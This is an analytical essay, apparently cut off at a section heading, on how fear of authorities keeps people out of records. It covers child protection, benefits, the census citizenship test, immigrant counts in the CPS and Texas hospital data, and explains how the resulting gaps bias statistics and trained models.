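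Even the two interviewees who used none of the three institutions wanted to. One had applied to several gyms and was about to start a course for personal trainers. In a survey, both would have looked as if they were hiding.

Use of medical care was nearly universal, probably in large part because Massachusetts enrolls eligible prisoners in Medicaid in the month before their release. If fear of records were the main obstacle, easier enrollment shouldn't have helped so much. But the sample was unlikely to include the most fearful people. Over 40% came through a city agency, and all the interviewees agreed to let a researcher record them on a university campus. Denver and colleagues recruited the rest through flyers, radio and word of mouth, and found similar levels of engagement among them.

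The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Brayne's respondents were in their late teens and twenties, and many had only been stopped by police, while the Massachusetts interviewees had a median age of 45 and had all served a substantial sentence. The outcomes also differ, since a person can have a regular doctor and still skip a visit she needs.

Anyone repairing the data needs to know which explanation is right. If people lack bank accounts because they have no identification or too little money, facts about income and housing may predict who is missing, and the data may be close to missing at random. If a father avoids banks because he owes child support, his absence depends on a debt and earnings that he has reason to conceal. Denver and colleagues also interviewed a man who kept his money in an account under his mother's name because he owed the government. The bank has a complete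 record of his spending, but under her name.

### Parents and child protection

Parents face agencies that can take their money or their children. *What's the Role of Child Protective Services?* (University of Texas at Austin, 2020) reports that American child protection authorities investigate the families of more than three million children a year, and that one child in three can expect an investigation at some point. It also summarizes research by the sociologist Kelley Fong, who found that professionals often refer families to child protection to get them help, so a mother who tells a nurse that she can't afford food may end up under investigation.

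*Surveilling system exposure and parental institutional disengagement* (Dwyer Emory and Sementilli, 2025) uses a long-running study of families to compare the criminal justice, child support enforcement and child protection systems. Parents with recent criminal justice contact of their own were more detached from formal institutions, as were fathers at risk of child support enforcement and mothers with exposure to child protection.

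That pattern fits fear fairly well, because each parent seems to respond to the agency with the most power over them. Poverty could also explain it, since it brings mothers to the attention of child protection and leaves fathers behind on support payments. The parents had contact with these systems before they disengaged, so disengagement can't simply have caused the contact, but a shared cause such as poverty could still have led to both.

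Mothers were also more likely to disengage when the father had recently been convicted or incarcerated, but fathers showed no similar response when this happened to mothers. The reason for a person's absence may be in someone else's file, as with citizen children in immigrant families. The mother may also have had less time and money for appointments while the father was in prison.

Parents often cannot stay away altogether. Children need vaccinations and have to go to school, and a missed checkup can itself attract attention. In *Concealment and Constraint*, Fong (2019) studied poor mothers' fears of child protection. The mothers seldom avoided systems entirely because of these fears, but engaged with them while "presenting themselves but not their full selves to authorities" (quoted in Denver and colleagues), which Fong calls selective visibility.

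These mothers produce what statisticians call item nonresponse, and it is very hard to see. The pediatrician's file shows regular visits and a growing child. It may omit the mother's depression or the boyfriend who moved in, and a model cannot distinguish a problem she concealed from one that does not exist. Fear of child protection would appear to have little effect on such families if it were measured by missed appointments.

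Neighbors may also withhold information. Georgia Tech's *Exploring Empathy in Mothers' Decisions to Call Child Protective Services* describes a later article by Fong, who interviewed 74 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island. The mothers hesitated to call the authorities about other parents even when they suspected abuse or neglect.

### Drug use in pregnancy

A pregnant woman who uses drugs may face both the police and child protection. *Opportunities to sustain matricentric models of community and person-centered care* counts 1,379 pregnant people arrested in the United States between January 2006 and June 2022, almost half of them in Alabama. *Prescribed and Penalized* describes how Massachusetts law treats a newborn's physical dependence on an addictive drug as an injury to the child, so clinicians report even mothers who took prescribed medication for opioid addiction.

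*Healthcare experiences of pregnant and postnatal women and healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, quotes an Australian woman who used drugs: "I didn’t seek any medical assistance until the seventh month, out of fear." An American woman wanted to enter a treatment program, but it had no opening. Meanwhile, she avoided her doctor because her name was already on a list after an earlier drug-exposed birth, and she believed the state would take her next child even if she stayed sober.

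Avoidance is easier to measure in prenatal care than in most areas, because nearly every birth produces a certificate, and American certificates record when that care began. A woman can avoid the clinic for seven months and still appear in the data when her child's birth is registered.

From spring 2014 until June 30, 2016, a Tennessee law allowed prosecutors to charge women with assault for using narcotics while pregnant. *Creating a Crime to Create Care* describes it as the only state law of its kind. Boone and McMichael (2021), in *State Created Fetal Harm*, found that the law reduced access to prenatal care and worsened birth outcomes. They estimate that it led to 20 more fetal deaths and 60 more infant deaths in 2015.

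A law that starts and stops on known dates provides better evidence than a comparison of people with different histories. But two years in one state provide little data for estimating rare events such as infant deaths, particularly during an opioid epidemic. The prenatal care result is more direct evidence of avoidance than the deaths are.

*Championing reproductive and perinatal health with the recovery community* cites research showing that women in states that classify drug use in pregnancy as child abuse start prenatal care later and are less likely to receive care after the birth. *Association of Punitive and Reporting State Policies Related to Substance Use* (Faherty, Kranz and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 4.6 million births in eight states. After states adopted punitive policies, more newborns had neonatal abstinence syndrome, or withdrawal after exposure to opioids in the womb.

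Faherty and colleagues did not measure whether women avoided care. More diagnoses could mean that frightened women went without treatment, that hospitals checked more carefully for withdrawal once the law made it important, or that states passed laws just as opioid use was rising. The evidence on alcohol is similarly uncertain. *Relationships between state-level general population alcohol policies and birth outcomes* cites a study of births from 1972 to 2013 in which five of eight policies on drinking in pregnancy were associated with higher odds of low birthweight or premature birth. It gives fear of child protection as one possible reason.

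If women do respond this way, prenatal charts from states with punitive laws will understate drug use. A model trained on those charts may then treat a baby's withdrawal as unexpected given the mother's history.

### Benefits and fraud investigators

Benefit offices have given people with criminal records good reason to stay away. In Operation Talon, officials called food stamp recipients who had outstanding warrants and told them there was a problem with their benefits or they had qualified for a bonus. When they came to the office, a sheriff's officer arrested them. According to research that Brayne cites, the program led to more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006.

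Yet the few relevant studies that measure take-up do not show avoidance. Brayne found no association between criminal justice contact and the use of food stamps or other nonmedical public assistance. *Support Seeking, System Avoidance, and Citizenship* (Bryan 2023) reached a similar conclusion using a national survey of an older generation. White Americans who had been in prison used public assistance more than people with similar eligibility who had not.

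Money may be the reason, since people who give up food stamps have less food that week, while people who skip a checkup lose nothing that day. People leaving prison may also get help with applications. But both studies compare people with and without criminal justice contact, so they provide little evidence about claimants who fear a fraud investigation but have had no contact with the police.

That second fear also leaves gaps in other records. Brayne describes a study by the sociologist Rourke O'Brien in which welfare recipients avoided banks because they thought caseworkers would look through their transactions for a reason to cut them off, even in states that did not ask for bank records. About a tenth of the people Denver and colleagues interviewed looked for part-time, occasional or off-the-books work to keep benefits with an income limit. In these cases the benefit file exists, and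 the gap is in the bank's or the employer's records. A model trained on payroll data would underestimate how much such people work.

Governments have since built much larger systems for matching records. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded the money back, a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. A court in The Hague had already struck down SyRI, a separate Dutch system that linked government files to flag possible fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and billed many of them for debts they did not owe.

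A British law passed in 2025 goes further into people's finances by letting the benefits department require banks to look for claimants whose accounts suggest they are breaking the rules. O'Brien's respondents feared something close to this. That same year, the U.S. Department of Agriculture demanded that states hand over personal data on food stamp recipients.

It is reasonable to expect that some eligible people stopped claiming benefits after the Dutch and Australian scandals, but testimony can't establish how many. Most of the people who told their stories had claimed benefits, which is how the authorities came to accuse them. A parent who read the news and never applied has no accusation to describe. To measure the effect, researchers would need to count eligible people who don't claim, before and after a matching program begins, and compare the change with the change among people the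 program doesn't reach. The staggered rollout of Secure Communities made that comparison possible for immigration enforcement, but a national program that starts everywhere at once leaves no obvious comparison group.

### Embarrassment in front of the doctor

Patients also keep things from doctors for reasons that have nothing to do with where the record might go. In surveys, they often cite embarrassment and the wish to avoid a lecture. Someone who lies about how much she drinks may simply want to avoid the doctor's reaction to the truth.

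*Reducing stigma in healthcare and law enforcement* reports interviews with 14 street-level sex workers, 13 of whom described feeling judged or looked down upon in health care. One couldn't bear how hospital staff looked at her, so she often stayed away and picked out her own abscesses, which became infected again. A guarantee that the police would never see her chart would not have brought her in, though 14 interviews can't show how common her case is.

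She does not meet the test for strategic absence, but her absence still distorts the hospital's data. The motives can also be hard to separate within one person. Another participant in the same study described a hospital bringing in a security guard to search the room for drugs, which could leave a patient both ashamed and afraid of being reported. A questionnaire that lets people choose only one reason would record either the shame or the fear, but not both.

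## How hidden people distort censuses and surveys

Shame and fear damage a count in the same way, because the size of the error depends on who is missing and not on why. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for that error:

recorded mean − true mean = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the file, and σ is the trait's standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between having the trait and being in the file. It is negative when people with the trait tend to stay out.

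The formula is an identity, so it holds for any file, however its gaps arose. To derive it, let R be 1 for people in the file and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be the trait. The recorded mean is the population average of R × Y, divided by f. Subtracting the true mean leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. The covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), where σ and √(f(1 − f)) are the standard deviations of Y and R, and dividing it by f gives the formula.

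Suppose that 10% of a million people have a trait that is risky to reveal. A survey gets responses from 60% of the people without the trait but only 30% of those with it. The data then cover 540,000 people without the trait and 30,000 with it, so the trait's share appears to be 5.3% instead of 10%. Here the response rate f is 0.57, the trait's standard deviation σ is 0.3, and the correlation ρ between having the trait and responding is about −0.18. The error is ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, which is −0.18 × 0.87 × 0.3, or −4.7 percentage points. A random sample of 40 people would typically miss by about as much. Yet anyone who mistook the 570,000 records for a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 points.

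Collecting more records can make the estimate less accurate. If an advertising campaign raises the response rate to 90% among people without the trait but leaves it at 30% among people with the trait, the file grows to 840,000 records and the recorded share falls to 3.6%. Population size doesn't appear in the formula either, so in a country of 100 million with the original response rates, 57 million records would still be only as accurate as a random sample of about 40 people. Even small differences in response greatly reduce accuracy. If 57% of the people with the trait responded, against 60% of the others, the file would be as accurate as a random sample of about 4,400.

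Nobody can compute ρ from the file, because it depends on the traits of people who did not respond. This is the usual problem with data missing not at random. An analyst needs an experiment or an outside source, and researchers had both for one much-disputed census question.

### The 2019 Census Test

In March 2018 the U.S. Commerce Secretary announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. Census counts determine political representation and government funding, so places with many immigrants stood to lose if immigrants stopped answering. In *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, Brown and Heggeness (2024) review several small studies that predicted a large effect. In one of them, 14.1% of Latinos who were willing to answer the census said they would refuse if it asked about citizenship. However, people's stated intentions predict only imprecisely whether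 they will answer a future census.

To test whether a citizenship question would reduce responses, the Census Bureau sent a replica of the census to 480,000 randomly chosen addresses between June and August 2019. Half of them got a version with the question. According to the *2019 Census Test Report*, 51.5% of households responded with the question and 52.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

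Brown and Heggeness went back to the same experiment and linked each address to tax, Medicaid, Social Security and other administrative records to work out who probably lived at the addresses where nobody answered. The households that reacted most were those with an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) holder. The tax authority issues ITINs to people who must pay taxes but can't get a Social Security number. The records don't include legal status, but ITIN holders are the group most likely to lack it.

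| Household has at least one | Fall in response when the form asks about citizenship |
|---|---|
| ITIN holder | 11.14% |
| Latin American noncitizen with a Social Security number | 5.70% |
| U.S.-born Hispanic person | 3.43% |
| Naturalized citizen from Latin America | 3.29% |
| Other noncitizen with a Social Security number | 2.67% |
| Naturalized citizen from elsewhere | 2.18% |

These are relative declines. Among households with an ITIN holder, 27.5% responded when the form left out the question, so an 11.14% decline lowers the rate by about three percentage points, to about 24.4%.

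This barely showed in the overall average because such households made up only 2.4% of the sample, and most of them were not responding anyway. A three-point fall among them lowers the overall response rate by 0.07 points. If every household in this most at-risk group had refused, the overall rate would have dropped by about 0.66 points, roughly the smallest difference that even this large test could have detected as statistically significant.

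The Bureau's analysts had looked for differences between groups, but they sorted addresses by neighborhood. Their category for areas with many noncitizens began at 11.1%, so almost nine in ten residents of such an area could be citizens with nothing to fear from the question. They found falls of 1.3% to 3.0%. Having a vulnerable person in the household evidently matters much more than having vulnerable neighbors.

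Fear didn't cause all of the decline. Response also fell significantly among non-Hispanic white households, some of which may have been protesting the question. Households with a U.S.-born Black member had one of the lowest response rates, about 35%, but it hardly changed when the form asked about citizenship. A low response rate therefore doesn't by itself indicate fear of a particular question. When Brown and Heggeness put all the groups into one statistical model, only households with an ITIN holder reacted significantly more than U.S.-born white households. Adjusting for income, housing and similar factors shrank that effect by about a quarter.

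#### People left off the form

A household can also respond and leave somebody out. Brown and Heggeness compared the number of people administrative records placed at an address with the number the household described. Without the citizenship question, the average shortfall was 0.08 people in U.S.-born white households and 1.78 in households that mixed ITIN holders with people who had Social Security numbers. Part of the 1.78 may be people who had moved away but whose records still showed their old address. When the question was included, the shortfall grew for households with an ITIN holder, a U.S.-born Hispanic member or a Native American member, though after adjustment the evidence for this was weak. Old addresses can't explain the growth, because they were equally common in both halves of the experiment.

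The online form provided a second check, because it asked how many people lived in the home before it asked about each of them. When the form included the citizenship question, the gap between the number of people reported and the number described was 36% larger. Respondents also abandoned the form 54% more often, though from a low level. The citizenship question came last among the questions about the first person, so a respondent who quit there had described no one else in the home. Among households with an ITIN holder, 1.6% quit at that point, compared with 0.14% of U.S.-born white households.

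#### What the test could not measure

In a real census, interviewers visit households that don't respond. The test had no such visits, so it could not measure how the question would affect the final count, as the Census Bureau acknowledges in *2019 Census Test Preliminary Results* (2019). Interviewers would have recovered some of the missing households. They are less likely to recover a person whom the household deliberately left off the form, because the household can also conceal that person from an interviewer. Brown and Heggeness conclude that the question would increase the undercount of households with noncitizens, which seems right, but the size of the increase is unknown.

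The Supreme Court ruled against the citizenship question two weeks into the Census Bureau's test of it, and the government dropped the question days later. NPR's *Census Bureau finds Latinos, Asians sensitive to now-blocked citizenship question* (2019) quotes the Bureau's warning that public opinion may have influenced how people responded. The news could have reassured some people and alarmed others. Robert Santos, then at the Urban Institute, suggested that the most worried people had already stopped answering the form with or without the question, which would make the results for the two versions look alike. Brown and Heggeness looked for this effect in an older survey that asks about citizenship. The response rate among households with an ITIN holder fell from 25.4% in 2016 to 24.6% in 2019, which they consider weak support at best because the change is small. The rate among all households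 fell by about as much over the same years.

Most of the nonresponse occurred even without the question. The response rate without it was 70.4% among U.S.-born white households, 43 points higher than among households with an ITIN holder. An analyst using only the returned forms would have estimated that households with an ITIN holder made up about 1.3% of all households, rather than 2.4%. Adding the question would have lowered the estimate to 1.1%. Keeping it off the census prevented that further drop, but not the larger one from 2.4% to 1.3%. By Meng's formula, even the returns without the question estimate this share about as well as a random sample of 180 households would.

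The records are also incomplete because they cover only people with a Social Security number or an ITIN, so the study leaves out anyone who has neither. Filing a tax return takes some willingness to deal with the government, so people who won't file may well react more strongly than those who do.

### How weighting turns missing people into other people

The Census Bureau already asks about citizenship in the Current Population Survey (CPS), for which it interviews about 60,000 households each month. The official unemployment rate comes from this survey. In 2025 the survey appeared to show immigrants leaving the country in huge numbers while the native-born population grew rapidly.

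The St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025) traces how this happened, starting with the raw interviews. The CPS had 5,867 respondents in January who were immigrants without U.S. citizenship, and 16.6% fewer by November. Over the same period, the number of naturalized immigrants fell by 5.6% and the number of native-born respondents by 6.2%.

Statisticians estimate a population from a survey by giving each respondent a weight, the number of people he or she represents. In January the average weight was about 3,400. They choose the weights so that the survey adds up to control totals, which are the Census Bureau's projections of the number of people of each age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. There is no control total for place of birth. Both sides of the dispute acknowledge this limitation, which the Center for Immigration Studies explains in *What to Make of Foreign-Born Numbers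 in the January 2026 Employment Data?*

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, 600 are native-born and 400 are foreign-born. A survey interviews 60 of the native-born and 40 of the foreign-born, so each respondent stands for 10 people. Then 10 of the foreign-born respondents disappear. The control total is still 1,000, so each of the remaining 90 respondents now stands for about 11.1 people.

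| | Before | Survey afterwards | Truth if the missing are hiding | Truth if the missing have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | 600 | 667 | 600 | 600 |
| Foreign-born | 400 | 333 | 400 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

The missing respondents represented 100 people. The weights add 100 people back to the total, but 67 of them are native-born. This error occurs because fear of deportation makes immigrants less likely to respond than native-born people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

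The survey's estimates are the same whether immigrants are hiding or have left, so they can't show which happened. The survey shows a decline of 67 in the immigrant population, but the true decline is zero if they are hiding and 100 if they have left. The rise it shows in the native-born population is false in both cases.

In the real CPS, the control totals also grew by 1.94 million adults between January and November, partly because the Bureau had projected continued immigration. The estimated number of foreign-born adults fell by 1.86 million, from 50.40 million to 48.54 million. The estimate for native-born adults therefore had to rise by the sum of these amounts, 3.80 million, even though fewer of them had answered. The average native-born respondent represented about 3,270 people in January and 3,540 in November.

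The native-born adult population can't grow that fast. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected that it would grow by about a million. The increase was also concentrated in the groups where the weighting would put it. The Washington Monthly's *native born employment has not soared* (2025) reports that between January and July the native-born population grew by 5.9% in groups with many noncitizens, such as Hispanics aged 25 to 64, and by 0.9% in all other groups. People interviewed in several months were not changing their answers about where they were born, so the increase probably didn't come from immigrants starting to tell interviewers they were born in the United States.

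Cox and East (2026), in *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0*, cite claims by the Department of Homeland Security and others that American-born workers were replacing departing immigrants, and point out that these claims rest on population counts from the Current Population Survey. They avoid those counts and study only the employment of people still in the survey.

### The payroll check

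The St. Louis Fed estimated how many immigrants had actually left by using employers' job reports, which don't depend on immigrants responding to a survey. Employers reported 499,000 new jobs between January and November, or about 512,000 after an adjustment for the CPS's wider definition of employment. If the native-born population grew by a million, as the CBO expected, and 59% of those people worked, they would have filled 590,000 jobs. That is 78,000 more than the adjusted total, so immigrant employment must have fallen by that amount. Since 63.5% of foreign-born adults work, this implies a net departure of about 123,000 people.

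Federal Reserve staff believed that actual job growth was only 187,000 and that the annual benchmark revision, due with the January 2026 jobs report, would lower the official number. Using their figure, the same calculation gives a net departure of 627,000. Both results are far below 1.86 million, and the St. Louis Fed concludes that most of the CPS decline came from immigrants who were still in the country but wary of government surveys.

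The conclusion is plausible, but the calculation is imprecise. If a revision removes 100,000 jobs, the estimate of departures rises by about 160,000. Worse, the method assumes that employment rates did not change. There are more than 222 million native-born adults, so if their employment rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point, they would hold 222,000 more jobs. That would raise the estimate of departures by 350,000. A half-point rise would be enough to reconcile the payroll data with the whole decline in the CPS.

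Other errors bias the estimate in different directions. Payroll data omit people who work off the books, so the calculation misses their departure. But it also counts immigrants who stay in the country and stop going to work as having emigrated. Cox and East found that this happens. In places where ICE arrests suddenly surged, employment among likely undocumented immigrants in industries such as construction and farming fell by about 4% compared with other places. They think the true effect may be larger, because the people most affected by ICE are probably also the most likely to stop answering the survey.

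### The case that the decline is real

The Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors lower immigration, had drawn wide attention to the numbers. Camarota and Zeigler (2025), in *Overall Foreign-Born Population Down 2.2 Million January to July*, attributed the fall mainly to people leaving in response to enforcement, and estimated that people in the country illegally accounted for 1.6 million of it. Critics replied that immigrants might have stopped responding to the survey. Camarota (2025), in *Is the Apparent Decline in the Immigrant Population Real?*, answered that there was no evidence of this because the response rate was falling no faster than in the previous three years.

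The overall response rate is a poor measure of whether immigrants are refusing, as it was in the Census Test. Noncitizens were about 7% of the CPS's respondents in January. If a tenth of them began to refuse, the total number of respondents would fall by about 0.7%. In a longer defense that October, *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey*, Camarota and Zeigler (2025) noted that by July the response rate was 0.6% below its earlier trend. This doesn't prove that immigrants were refusing, but it is about the drop that refusals by a tenth of noncitizens would cause.

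Camarota and Zeigler also checked for skipped questions. The Bureau fills in a value for each one and flags it, and the share of flagged answers on birthplace and citizenship stayed low all year. This is reasonable evidence about the people who agreed to an interview. But someone who is afraid of the survey can refuse the whole interview, or have a relative answer and not mention her, and neither would show up as a skipped question.

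The two sides disagree more directly about households new to the survey. A household takes part for four months, is left out for eight and returns for four more. Camarota and Zeigler found no sudden loss of immigrants among households in their first month. The St. Louis Fed compared the whole first round of interviews with the second and found that the extra loss of noncitizens was much more pronounced in the first. Families leaving the country should reduce both rounds to a similar degree, so this pattern fits reluctance to respond better than departure. The findings may differ because Camarota and Zeigler counted all immigrants up to August, while the St. Louis Fed counted noncitizens up to November. Estimates from samples this small also vary considerably by chance.

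Their best argument is about the weights. The control totals for 2025 assumed strong immigration, and much of the growth they built in was among Hispanics and Asians, who are disproportionately foreign-born. That should have raised the estimated number of immigrants, but the estimate fell. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that the missing people left, because the estimate would also have fallen if they had stayed and stopped answering.

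Camarota and Zeigler add that job growth slowed from 171,000 a month in late 2024 to 27,000 between May and August, that more people were quitting jobs in restaurants, hotels and construction, and that newspapers ran many stories about families going home. This evidence suggests that some immigrants left or stopped arriving, which hardly anyone disputes, but it is little help in estimating whether the number was 200,000 or two million. They concede that they cannot entirely rule out a large role for nonresponse.

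### Revisions and the latest estimates

In early 2026 the government gave the CPS new control totals, based on much lower estimates of migration. In *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought*, Camarota (2026) reported that the foreign-born population in February 2026, calculated with the new weights, was 1.1 million smaller than in January 2025. He called this a substantial decline but warned that the growth in native-born workers partly reflected the weighting. The 1.1 million figure is also flawed, because the January 2025 estimate still used the old weights.

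Camarota also cited the St. Louis Fed as having estimated, after adjusting for the problem, that native-born workers gained 590,000 jobs. That misreads the calculation, in which the 590,000 is an input. The St. Louis Fed got it by multiplying the CBO's population projection by an average employment rate, so it would have been the same whatever happened to native-born workers that year.

By summer 2026 the measured decline in the foreign-born population had grown again. *USA Foreign Born Population Declines by 3 Million* (Sundance, 2026), a post on a pro-Trump blog, relays a CIS report that put the drop at 2.9 million between January 2025 and July 2026. The post credits deportations for the decline.

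Estimates that count arrivals and departures separately are much smaller. Edelberg, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the 2020s Immigration Surge and Decline*, warn that the CPS "is NOT a source of immigration estimates". In January they estimated net migration for 2025 at between −525,000 and +115,000. The American Enterprise Institute's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), a joint project with the Brookings Institution, has the newest figures, from December 2026. It projects net migration of between −890,000 and −340,000 for 2026. Gooding (2026), in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*, reports that the range for 2025 is now −260,000 to −70,000. Most of the change from 2024 to 2025 came from arrivals, which fell from about 4.7 million to 2.6 million. Departures rose only from 2.5 million to between 2.6 and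 2.8 million.

The low end for 2025 plus half of the low end for 2026 gives a net outflow of about 700,000 by mid-2026, a quarter of the CPS decline. Deaths also shrink the foreign-born population, and U.S. births don't offset them, but deaths cannot plausibly account for the rest. So net migration probably did turn negative, as CIS maintained, but most of the decline in the survey was people who had not left. Voluntary departures are the uncertain part of this estimate, because people who leave on their own don't usually notify anyone.

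The Census Bureau partly got around this problem by using survey data from Mexico. Mexico's labor force survey asks people where they lived a year earlier, and a family that has returned to Mexico has no reason to fear ICE when it answers. The Census Bureau's *New Population Estimates Show Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) describes how the Bureau used these answers to raise its estimates of emigration. The answers also showed an increase in U.S.-born people moving to Mexico, mostly children who had probably gone with Mexican-born parents. The Bureau still estimated a net gain of 1.3 million people from migration in the year to June 2025, but half of that year fell in 2024, when many more immigrants were arriving.

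The Census Bureau also used the Current Population Survey (CPS) as a guide to emigration, while cautioning that a falling count can reflect nonresponse or the control totals. It then based the new control totals for the 2026 CPS on its estimates. If some of the 2025 decline came from people hiding rather than leaving, part of that error may have passed into the totals that statisticians now use to correct the survey.

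## What predictive and language models learn from records with people missing

A survey that misses people produces a wrong total. Correcting that total doesn't correct the predictions of a model trained on the same records, because the model's error can differ for each kind of person.

Training selects the model with the smallest average error on the available records. Suppose a model has to estimate the probability that someone has diabetes (Y = 1) from facts X, such as age and district. Let q be the share with diabetes among recorded people with the same X. If the model assigns all of them the probability f, its average error under log loss, a standard measure, is

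−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

The expected training loss is smallest when the model's prediction f equals q = P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1), the probability among people in the records with facts X. Nothing in the training moves the prediction toward P(Y = 1 | X), the probability among everyone with those facts. Reward models have the same limitation because they learn from the people who gave feedback.

In odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference:

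odds in the records = odds among everyone × P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X, Y = 0)

The fraction is 1 if the data are missing at random. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two districts have diabetes, which is odds of 0.25, but in one district people with diabetes are half as likely to be on file as people without it. The odds in that district's records are 0.125, or a probability of 11%, and a health department relying on the model would send the district about half the nurses it needs. Weighting the records by age or district, as surveys do, doesn't correct this error because the weights also depend only on X.

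Sometimes a model should learn P(Y | X, R = 1), the distribution of outcomes among people who appear in the data, given their characteristics. A hospital planning next week's beds, for example, should study the patients who come in, as long as the same sorts of patients keep coming. The model's predictions can become unreliable when someone applies it to people who stay away, or when the reasons for staying away change.

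### Fewer and costlier visits in Texas

Since November 2024, an order from the governor has required Texas hospitals to ask every patient whether they are lawfully present in the United States. The Texas Health and Human Services Commission's *Executive Order GA-46 Reporting for Collection of Information on Hospital Costs* sets out the question, which patients may decline to answer. The Texas Tribune found that visits by patients who declared themselves undocumented fell from about 30,000 in November 2024 to 20,345 in August 2025, while the average cost of a visit rose from $3,409 to $5,100. Visits by lawfully present patients rose by 14%.

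At most part of the rise in the average came from patients with minor complaints staying home while the seriously ill kept coming, which would raise the average without anyone getting sicker. The November visits cost about $102 million in total and the August visits about $104 million. If the remaining visits were just the expensive part of the old ones, the nearly 10,000 missing visits would have cost about nothing.

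*Executive Order GA-46 Fiscal Year 2025 Reported Data* (2026) breaks down the state's figures by type of visit, which helps show where the problem is. Its table compares November 2024 with the monthly average for June to August 2025.

| | Visits per month | Average cost | Total cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 23,943 → 15,137 | $1,179 → $1,390 | $28.2m → $21.0m |
| Hospital stays | 6,800 → 5,479 | $10,879 → $14,309 | $74.0m → $78.4m |
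| All | 30,743 → 20,616 | $3,324 → $4,824 | $102.2m → $99.4m |

For emergency visits, the loss of milder cases alone could explain the rise in average cost. The missing visits would have cost about $810 each, which is plausible for fevers and sprains. It can't fully explain the rise for hospital stays, because their total cost went up even though there were about 1,300 fewer stays a month. Hospital stays also made up a larger share of all visits, but that accounts for only about a third of the rise in the overall average.

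Ivan Melendez, the chief medical officer of Hidalgo County on the Mexican border, told The Texas Tribune that people were waiting longer for treatment and coming in with more serious illness. This is one doctor's impression, but declared visits in the county had fallen by more than 40%.

Accounting could plausibly explain the rise in the average cost per visit instead. Young (2025), then head of the state health commission, initially told the governor that November, the first month of reporting, had cost more than $121 million. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the state had lowered the figure to $118 million by July, and the later summary gives $102.2 million. If the first figure was right, the average cost per visit rose by about 23%, not 45%. The winter numbers also look odd. From December to February, hospitals reported 121,554 emergency visits by patients without Medicaid, more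 than twice as many as in the next quarter, at less than half the usual cost per visit. The governor also didn't require hospitals to report the cost of treating lawfully present patients, so there is no way to check whether care became more expensive for everyone.

The 32% fall in recorded visits is also ambiguous, because the state counts only visits by undocumented patients who declare their status. These patients may have made fewer visits, or a smaller share of them may have declared. If visits didn't change, the share declaring fell by 32%, for example from 60% to 41%. Patients who stopped declaring might have claimed to be lawfully present, but hospitals see about a million lawfully present patients a month, so another 10,000 would have raised that count by only 1%, which would be hard to detect within the 14% increase. The costs don't show which happened, because the mix of patients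 willing to declare may also have changed.

A model trained on the August records would associate undocumented patients with bills one and a half times as large as in November. That might be a good prediction for the next patient who says they are undocumented. But as an estimate of what undocumented Texans need, it leaves out those who stayed home and those who came for care but didn't answer the question about their status.

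### Low use mistaken for low need

The best-known example of a model that treated care received as a measure of need is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of it in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs, on the theory that sicker people cost more. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because of unequal access to care and unequal treatment, not because Black patients were hiding. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of this group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

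The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and the cost data had no blanks. The error was using cost as a measure of illness. Obermeyer's team then worked with the manufacturer to predict a mix of cost and health, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company to demand changes.

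That repair is less useful when people avoid care out of fear. The researchers could measure health because the patients had diagnoses and test results on file. Someone who stays away from doctors has few diagnoses as well as low costs, so a model that predicts recorded illness will also underestimate her need.

The Texas Tribune describes a 54-year-old undocumented woman in Edinburg who fell at a child's birthday party in October 2025, hit her head and begged her family not to take her to the hospital. In the following weeks she had headaches and trouble seeing. A hospital's records would have correctly shown that she spent $0 there in those weeks, and its cost model would have counted that as a sign of good health.

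### Events that nobody reports

Her fall shows another problem. Many files record what happened and have no entry for what didn't, so a program that prepares them for training typically turns a missing entry into a zero. A model trained on hospital files to predict head injuries would count her among the people who had none. What such a model learns is

P(recorded event | X) = P(event | X) × P(report | event, X)

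If everyone reports the same share of events, the predictions are too low but the ranking of places and people is still correct, and one good outside estimate is enough to rescale them. If fear makes the share vary, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose one district has 100 burglaries a year and residents report 60% of them, while another has 120 and residents, afraid of the police, report 40%. The police would record 60 burglaries in the first district and 48 in the second, and a model trained on those records would send patrols to the first, even though the second has more burglaries.

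Late reports also cause errors. The Edinburg woman went to a clinic three months after her fall, when she still had dizzy spells and some memory loss. Unless someone there wrote down the date of the fall, a model of how head injuries develop would treat her January visit as the start of the injury and learn that some head injuries cause lasting symptoms from the first day.

Missing records can also make a model overestimate risk. Dallas County's public health clinics gave 9,578 vaccines in August 2025, down from 16,412 a year earlier, and the county's health director attributes the drop to fear of immigration enforcement. Some of the children who stayed away probably went unvaccinated. Others may have been vaccinated at charity clinics, and a measles forecast based only on the county clinics' records would count them as unprotected.

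### Using blanks as predictors

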